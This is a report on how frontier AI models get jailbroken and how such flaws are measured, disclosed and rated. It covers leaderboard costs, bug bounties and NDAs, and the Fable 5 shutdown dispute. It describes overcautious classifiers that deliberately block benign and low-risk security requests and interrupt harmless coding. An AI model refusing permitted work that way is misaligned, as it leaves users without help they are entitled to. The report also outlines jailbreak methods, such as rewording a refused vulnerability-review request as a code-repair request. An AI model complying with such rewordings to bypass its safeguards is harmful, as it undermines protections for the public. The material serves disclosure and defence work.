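This version gives less credit for near-duplicates, because ten variants of one trick reveal only one weakness. By this estimate, breaking Gemini costs between $307 and $581 in the four areas where it failed. The change reverses the order of Grok's areas. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls cyber Grok's weakest area, at $24. In the second estimate, cyber costs $206, the most of the four areas in which anyone broke Grok, probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were alike. The order of the models stays the same and is the more trustworthy result. The formula also includes what the provider charges for each attempt, so a company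 could make its model look less secure just by cutting its prices.

Biology was the exception for the weaker models. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four. The expert's biology jailbreaks also all failed on Grok 4.5, although ten of them had worked on the earlier Grok 4.3. The announcement's statement that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested" is therefore too strong. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as its predecessor, so protecting a model against one kind of request evidently doesn't always protect it against others.

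The automatic graders were cautious about counting attacks as successful. Compared with human judges, they wrongly counted about 2% of failed attacks as successes and missed about 24% of the real successes. They didn't check whether the answers were correct, so some jailbreaks counted as successful may have produced useless instructions.

The perfect scores call for caution for two reasons. First, the test deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Second, both companies had already had some practice. Anthropic thanks FAR.AI in its 2026 paper for attacking earlier versions of its classifiers, which may have helped Claude against the same group's methods. Fable 5 had also just been patched. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports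 that it returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after the US government had restricted it over a jailbreak. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later.

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It is stronger evidence that the models that failed are poorly defended than that the others are safe, since the attacks were cheap and other companies already had working defences against them. An attacker needs only one capable model that will help, so Claude's safeguards do little to stop someone who can switch to Grok.

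### Rising costs or no final fix

On an optimistic reading, models are following the same path as phones, and jailbreaks for dangerous requests will become too difficult for most people. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. Some experts have become more hopeful too. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, as having been "fairly bearish" about defences until recently.

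Weak safeguards may also improve quickly once a company works on them. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16 in July, against 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. A later edition of the ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, gives Grok 4.7 High a score of 93. F5 sells security products, and a high score on its tests doesn't show how a model would do against an attacker who adapts. Still, a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

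The pessimistic view is that jailbreaks can never be fully patched, because a model has no firm boundary between data and commands and people can always reword a request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, including the improved ones. Progress is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Even a well-defended model could be much easier to break on requests that its developer had not focused on.

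The two readings are more compatible than they sound, because phones never got a final fix either. Spyware makers still break into iPhones, and Apple still patches the flaws they use. Apple succeeded by making the attacks cost millions, so the useful question is whether jailbreaking a model can keep getting more expensive in the same way.

A good reason to doubt this is that Apple's hardening targets errors that engineers can define exactly, while a classifier learns what is dangerous from examples, and an attacker can look for a request unlike any of them. But however strange the request, the reply must contain the dangerous information in a form that a person can decode, so a classifier that checks both requests and replies has a second chance to catch it. This helps the defender, though less so with facts that look harmless until someone combines them.

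Patching also helps only on hosted models. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* ranks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fourth of 31 for capability and 24th for security. If open models stay only a few months behind, making Claude harder to jailbreak will mostly delay patient attackers rather than stop them.

The prices published so far can't settle the matter. An iPhone exploit chain worth millions can take over a stranger's phone, whereas FAR.AI's $14,000 is the least an attacker with its toolkit would expect to spend finding a prompt. A better test would give equally skilled teams the same budget and let them adapt their attacks to each new generation of models. It would also record how many harmless requests each model refused, since a developer can always make jailbreaks harder by making the model refuse more requests.

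The most informative measurement would be how long a team takes to find another jailbreak after a patch blocks its last one. If that time grows with each patch while refusals stay low, the developer is closing off whole classes of attack, as Apple did. If a few hours of rewording are enough every time, the patches are only blocking particular prompts.

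## Reporting flaws: disclosure, bounties and the law

A developer can patch a jailbreak only after learning about it, and the people who find jailbreaks often work elsewhere. They can tell the developer, tell everyone, sell what they know or keep it to themselves. Software hackers had the same options and spent years arguing over which was right. Most AI companies now apply the resulting conventions to flaws reported in their websites or apps, but few apply them to jailbreaks.

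### Full and coordinated disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw in detail without waiting for the maker to fix it. Hackers took it up in the 1990s because private reports often failed to get flaws fixed. Nobody could call a flaw theoretical once a working exploit was public, and users could at least switch off the faulty program. But criminals read the same reports, and until a patch came out they could use the flaw against anyone who still needed the program.

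iPhone jailbreakers practised full disclosure whenever they released a tool that used an unpatched flaw. Vice covered one such release in 2020, which relied on a flaw that Apple, according to one of the hackers, did not know about. Pwn20wnd, who had found it, argued that iPhones were getting more secure every year because Apple learned from public jailbreaks. Apple could have learned as much from a private report, but then it would have closed the hole and there would have been no jailbreak.

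Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. CERT/CC has acted as a go-between since 1988, the year of the Morris worm. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it takes in a report, arranges fixes with every company whose product has the flaw, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which the finder could still warn other affected companies in private. CERT/CC is independent of those companies, so none of them can suppress a report indefinitely.

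Some finders also set a deadline for disclosure. In April 2023, Google's Threat Analysis Group and Amnesty International discovered that attackers were breaking into iPhones through malicious links, using flaws Apple had not yet patched. Apple got seven days' notice before disclosure, according to Beer (2023), and released a fix on 7 April. The short deadline made sense because the attackers already had the exploit, so keeping the flaws secret mainly protected the attackers. When nobody else seems to know about a flaw, the maker has a better case for more time.

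Bug bounties added money to this arrangement. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first one, also helped make coordinated disclosure an industry norm. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software flaws has typical terms. Under its May 2026 rules, finders must supply a working demonstration, and only the first to report a flaw gets paid. Finders may not look at more data than they need to prove the flaw exists, or threaten to publish unless Anthropic pays. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and never to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

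Anthropic also supports finders' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, so a finder who follows them can't impose a time limit like the seven-day one that hurried Apple.

Other bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder from discussing the flaw. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave have found that these agreements are spreading and weakening the custom of eventually publishing flaws. Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when payment isn't certain.

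### Who accepts reports of jailbreaks

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI leave jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes, partly because they see no single bug to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternative Google recommends, reporting bad answers from inside the product. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but nobody acknowledged the report and they had no way to track it. Another form included a question about why the content was illegal in the user's country and a warning that Google might take no action. Neither option had a place to explain the method used to get the answer, which is what a developer would most need to know to block the method.

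SpaceXAI directs people to an e-mail address for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to it about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the message without telling him, but he had no way to know whether he should keep trying.

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2024 programme offered up to $15,000 to security researchers it selected from applicants, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Its current programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Anthropic gives accepted applicants the questions and free access to a model with its latest classifiers, then grades their results using an internal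 rubric.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got all ten of its biological and chemical questions answered. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the same sum in April 2026 for getting five questions answered. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the temporary bounty a permanent private programme. Participants still have to apply and sign an NDA, which in the earlier rounds covered everything they typed, received or found.

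Anthropic's biological programme is about as secretive. Participants may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely, so it could describe a participant's discovery in a paper while the participant was still forbidden to mention it.

In summer 2026 Anthropic opened a very different programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, after the US government had restricted the model over one such jailbreak. The programme doesn't pay for reports, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers.

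| Programme | Open to | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: software flaws | Anyone not under US sanctions | Varies | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic: biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | None | After agreeing on timing |
| OpenAI: biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | NDA applies |

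Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes to outside pressure. After the government stepped in, they argue, Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and nobody had pressed it as hard on biology. The timing supports them. Anthropic could reply that a software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can quickly protect people against a disease. This is a good reason to keep the working prompt and the model's answers secret. It may also justify hiding the test questions, since they reveal what Anthropic thinks an attacker most needs to learn. But it doesn't explain why someone should need permission to say, long after the fix, that they found a jailbreak.

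Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside these programmes has "nowhere to safely disclose" a jailbreak for weapons advice. This is too strong in the case of Anthropic, which invites anyone, in both its bounty rules and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, to e-mail jailbreaks in enough detail to reproduce them. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope, so a cautious researcher might not trust its promise of legal protection to cover the testing that found the jailbreak.

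### The argument over secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that someone with a dangerous jailbreak can either sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that bars them from discussing it or, as many do, publish it on X. The choice is worse when the jailbreak works on several companies' models, because an NDA with one developer may forbid telling the others. Governments may not hear about it either. The company, which has a reputation to protect, also decides how serious the report is, using criteria the finder can't see. Even Gleave's FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, reports that developers listen but dispute the severity, choose their own timetable and don't promise to act.

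Google's main counter-argument is that a programme for individual reports is unsuitable because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the work takes so long, but even if Google is right, its staff still have to know what they are working on. The difficulty is a reason not to promise a quick fix or pay for every variant, but it doesn't justify refusing a description of the method.

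Developers have a better argument for secrecy itself. Software users who know about a flaw can often protect themselves by installing a patch or disconnecting a machine. Anthropic repeats the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible disclosure. But only the developer of a hosted model can repair its safeguards, so the public can do little with a working prompt except jailbreak the model. Outsiders can still use the information that the safeguards failed and how long they stayed broken, which a company could release without the prompt.

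Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because they fear being sued. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This shows that developers worry about liability, but not that the worry explains why any particular company ignored a report. OpenAI itself pays people to create written records of risks. Ignoring an e-mail is also a poor legal strategy, since the sender could later use their copy to show that the company had been warned.

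Secrecy may also drive away good testers. Hacker News comments on OpenAI's April bounty were mostly critical, and one reader with relevant interests wrote that an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Pliny had earlier turned down an Anthropic bounty because the company wouldn't open its data. A few complaints can't show how many skilled people stay away. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has acknowledged that someone without a well-paid, legitimate channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

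Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but limit them to full prompts and harmful answers, and let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. They want companies to publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and ideally to let finders appeal to such an expert. They also want programmes to run all year and cover more than one kind of harm. Finally, they want developers to share jailbreak data through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that has brokered an agreement to share it among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

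In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade each report, and notify all affected developers and relevant governments at once. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how long each developer took to fix its models. Companies would then no longer grade reports about their own models, provided their funding didn't influence the grades. But a single organisation holding working weapons jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for thieves, and each additional recipient of a report could leak it.

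### One report for many companies

In 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposed extending the software industry's disclosure process to AI flaws that aren't security problems. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a fuller plan by 34 authors from computing, law, security and policy. The plan starts from the observation that a flaw in one model often "transfers" to similar models, yet researchers who find one tend to tell a single developer or nobody.

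Under the plan, finders would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw concerns what a model writes, the report should also state how often the bad output appears. That figure would help with reports like those Google's staff couldn't reproduce. Developers would accept anonymous reports and extend their bounties to safety flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone able to help, from suppliers of training data to the makers of apps built on the model. It would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw from the public and consider requests for more time.

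Some of the same people released a working demonstration called FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared twelve existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, yet most didn't ask for details developers said they needed, such as the model's exact version and whether the person had used it through a website or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already disclosed the flaw publicly or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first. A researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more just to fill in the forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

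FLARE-AI replaces these with one form. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The website then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, government agencies and databases that should receive it. Reporters can send the file to whichever of these they choose, or download it and submit it themselves. The site doesn't keep a copy, so it has no central store of unpatched jailbreaks for an attacker to steal.

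CERT/CC is one place to report a flaw. Its specialists review reports submitted through its case-handling platform, VINCE, and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think a report warrants the effort. They may also assign the flaw a CVE number and publish a note, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

At launch, though, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The 49 experts consulted on the design included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but their involvement doesn't commit those companies to respond to reports. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. They acknowledge that large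 companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to it.

In 2026 the US government created its own clearing house, Gold Eagle, which the Treasury runs. Companies use it for a different purpose, to share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI models have found, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

### Phone owners, account holders and the law

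US copyright law forbids people to break digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, even on a device they own. An iPhone's software is such a work, so the law could have applied to people who jailbroke their own phones. The exemption granted in 2010 removed that threat for phones but didn't cover games consoles, and Sony sued Hotz the following year for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3.

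A chatbot's user doesn't usually break a lock of this kind. The main obstacle is the contract that governs the user's account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Longpre and Appel add that terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of either ban could deter researchers. A company that objects can close the account or threaten to sue for breach of contract.

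A copyright exemption for AI research would therefore help less than the phone exemption did. It would protect researchers from claims under one law, but the company could still close their accounts. An iPhone jailbreaker has no such account to lose, and neither does someone testing an open-weight model on their own computer.

The US Copyright Office reviews the phone exemption and others like it every three years. Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that the exemption for security research is among those under review for 2027 to 2030. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies since September 2026 to give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. A jailbreak could trigger this duty only if it counted as a vulnerability under the Act.

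For now, researchers who test hosted models depend mainly on safe harbours, in which a company promises not to act against people who test in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked developers for a legal safe harbour to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to stop companies from closing their accounts. Phone jailbreakers did not need the technical protection, but losing an account can end a chatbot tester's research even without a lawsuit.

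The proposal's most important condition was that a company should not have sole discretion, as Meta and Anthropic then did, to decide who is acting in good faith. In May 2026 Anthropic still kept that decision for itself in its bounty rules, although it promised to presume good faith in people who followed them. Longpre and Appel proposed that a company take legal action only if there is evidence that the researcher broke its published rules. This is fairer to researchers, since they can check beforehand what the company allows.

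Developers have reason to hesitate over the technical promise, because a researcher asking for a nerve agent recipe types much the same words as a terrorist, and a terrorist can claim to be doing research if caught. If a company had to prove bad faith before closing an account, it might leave a dangerous one open. It could instead suspend the account at once and let an outside reviewer decide quickly whether to restore it. The reviewer would need some evidence, such as a research plan registered in advance.

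No company can promise immunity from criminal law. If someone gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material, keeping or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. FLARE-AI therefore asks about such material at the start and directs the person to the proper authorities without accepting it. Longpre and colleagues found that few existing systems gave any guidance on this, so a well-meaning person could have broken the law by attaching a screenshot.

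### Embargoes without a fix date

An embargo ends when publication is reasonably safe. For a software flaw, this is usually some time after the patch comes out. A jailbreak that works on many companies' models may never become safe to publish, because each company makes its own changes at its own pace and new models can have the same weakness. Copies of open-weight models may never receive a fix.

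The timing of 0DIN's public entries for the jailbreaks it receives can be irregular. 0DIN (2025) published one in November 2025, eight months after its disclosure date, and left the finder anonymous. The entry lists eighteen affected models from nine developers. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5.2, in December 2025, so somebody must have added it after publication. The technique, or a variant of it, apparently still worked on a model that didn't exist when the finder reported the technique.

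Another entry, covering eleven models from six developers, took almost a year to appear, and 0DIN (2026) credited the finder by name and handle. A third, covering eight models from five developers, took three days to appear, according to the dates in 0DIN (2026). 0DIN rated all three low in severity, so severity alone can't explain the difference. The entries don't record whether or when each developer fixed its models, so readers can't tell what the embargo achieved.

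A jailbreak may also still work after the developer says it is fixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a complaint from a researcher who, with collaborators at Carnegie Mellon's CERT, described seven ways to jailbreak language models that July. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, the researcher tried one of them again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic didn't answer later reports about it. This is only the researcher's account, and a prompt can fail in a company's tests and later succeed by chance. But if the account is right, anyone who published the prompts after Anthropic marked the jailbreak "resolved" would have released one that still worked.

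Two changes to the old procedure would help. The embargo could end after a fixed period even if some companies haven't finished, as with the deadline Apple faced in 2023. The finder could then publish only a general description, the names of the affected models and the results of a retest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals allow for both changes. If the prompt is withheld, a fixed deadline mainly puts pressure on companies that haven't acted, though it would be reckless if it meant releasing a prompt that unlocked weapons advice.

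Developers of hosted models also have an advantage over software makers because they can fix a flaw without distributing the fix. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a security patch, which is why companies that share a flawed component try to release their patches together. When a developer retrains its classifier, attackers learn only that some prompts have stopped working, so one company can fix its model early without revealing much about the others. The larger risk is that someone leaks the prompt while slower companies are still fixing their models.

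Credit is easier to preserve than the embargo, since a finder's name reveals nothing about the method. It also matters to people like the hobbyist who told Inie and colleagues that he wanted somebody to hire him. But deciding who deserves credit is difficult. Many jailbreaks recombine tricks that have been public for years, and two people may arrive at the same combination independently. If they report it to different companies, each may be the first to report it to that company. A shared register of dated reports could show who was first, but recognising duplicates would be a problem, as it was for Google.

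## Rating how serious a jailbreak is: the Fable 5 dispute

To decide how urgently to act on a software flaw, security teams usually start with its score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no accepted equivalent in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one was. Anthropic's newest model went offline for more than two weeks as a result.

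### The standard score for software flaws

A CVSS base score combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw scores higher if the attack works over the internet, needs no account and doesn't depend on a victim clicking on something. An exploit like checkm8, which requires physical access to the phone, therefore scores lower than one that does the same thing remotely. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a logging component, got the maximum of 10 because a stranger could take over a server by sending it some text.

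CVSS gives software makers, their customers and regulators a common scale for how serious a flaw is. Before it existed, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, people wasted effort translating between incompatible scales. But the base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet or does anything important. Organisations can adjust the score for their own circumstances, though most don't. The newsletter cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone works no better than choosing at random.

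The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal deadlines for fixing flaws on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure called SSVC. Another alternative, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a particular flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, teams that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

CVSS is also a poor fit for jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks do none of the three kinds of damage it counts, so someone applying it strictly would have to give a score of 0 even to a jailbreak that produces weapons advice.

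### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block the dangerous part of those abilities. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

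Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, soon got Fable to identify vulnerabilities it had at first refused to look for. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

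On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, an official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A formal order followed at 5:21 p.m.

The order was an export control, a legal restriction on foreign access to sensitive technology. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about ten that evening. Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Washington had apparently never before forced a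 commercial AI product offline.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described this single filter as the fix that ended the standoff.

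Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had imposed the controls, said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards. The government had treated the safeguards as a national security problem, but Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were extraordinarily strong.

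### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's AI czar, explained the order on X the next day. According to his account, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner that both sides trusted had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Sacks, and would lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

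Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He wrote that the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, yet now put keeping a consumer product online ahead of safety. He found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious. He denied that this dispute was connected to the company's earlier clashes with the government. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, after a disagreement over the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

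Anthropic had replied to the order on the evening it arrived. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the jailbreak as narrow. In the demonstration the company had seen, Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a fair and transparent process.

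The two accounts differ most on whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem. The official who spoke to Axios supports Sacks on one point, that the government tried persuasion before sending the order. But Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice it could only withdraw the model or refuse. The company did have some knowledge of the problem, since it said in its statement that evening that it had already reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

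Sacks's explanation also doesn't account for the whole order. A flaw in Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen partners. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why the order included Mythos and why officials chose an export control. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence the order, the order is weak evidence of how serious officials thought the jailbreak was on its own.

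### What security professionals thought

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, and asked for her opinion. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Fable had found a bug, fixed it and tested the repair, which is work that defenders need every day. She thought that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and that foreign and open-weight models would match it within months anyway.

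Moussouris had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported vulnerabilities or responded to break-ins, and she spent years on the US team that renegotiated it. She joked about printing T-shirts with the words "this shirt is a munition". Opponents of US export controls on encryption had worn similar shirts in the 1990s, printed with a few lines of restricted code.

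Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so other specialists couldn't check her reading of it.

On 15 June about 100 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris signed it, as did the chief executive of Sophos and a former security chief of Facebook. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The letter is good evidence that people who protect networks valued these models, but weaker evidence about the risk, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

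### Whether it was a jailbreak

The Amazon researchers gave Fable code that contained security flaws. When it refused to review the code for flaws, they asked it to repair the code instead. Some of the flaws were publicly known, and the researchers had planted others.

Moussouris and Anthropic describe the most sensitive result differently. According to Moussouris, the researchers took several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic writes that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a common way to test a repair is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works.

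Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what Fable's safeguards were meant to prevent. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. It always tries to block overtly criminal work, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits, because it can't yet tell who is asking. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is low-risk, and fixing known ones is benign. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones, so that its classifiers are less likely to miss a dangerous request. It made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable than for earlier models.

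Under this scheme, Anthropic had little wish to withhold most of what the researchers obtained, and Fable first refused because its safeguards include a safety margin. Anthropic therefore calls the technique a minor jailbreak. This seems more accurate than Moussouris's claim that nothing was bypassed, because the model refused a request and then gave much the same help when the researchers reworded it. The exploit demonstration also came close to something the classifiers are meant to block. However, Anthropic published its detailed list of categories only after the dispute, when it knew where the Amazon technique would fall.

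The case for treating the jailbreak as serious depends on whether it would have worked on code with flaws that only Fable's underlying model could find. The researchers' experiment couldn't show this, because other models could produce the same results. When Anthropic retested other models on the same vulnerabilities, several less capable ones found them too, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If the technique had worked on harder code, Sacks would have been right that it gave the public some of Mythos's abilities. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, and nobody has published evidence that it did. Testing it on harder code, ideally before shutting down the model, would have settled the question.

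### Anthropic's severity scale

Counting jailbreaks would not have helped much in rating how serious they were. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty programme 0DIN worked on Fable on its first day. The shutdown interrupted the testing, so the true number may be higher. By the same count, 91 worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, both of which stayed online. These totals suggest that Fable was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but they don't measure how much harm any of the jailbreaks could do.

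When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and published an early version for comment. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and scores each on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|---|
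| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | It speeds up even experts | Other tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | One technique works for many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
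| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get hold of the technique? | It is already public | Finding it takes months, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

The first and third axes concern different skills. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that anyone can use may still produce nothing that would interest a competent hacker. Capability gain also falls if many of the answers are wrong, because an attacker then needs expertise to pick out the correct ones.

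The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores, because otherwise a useless trick could get a high rating just for being easy and well known.

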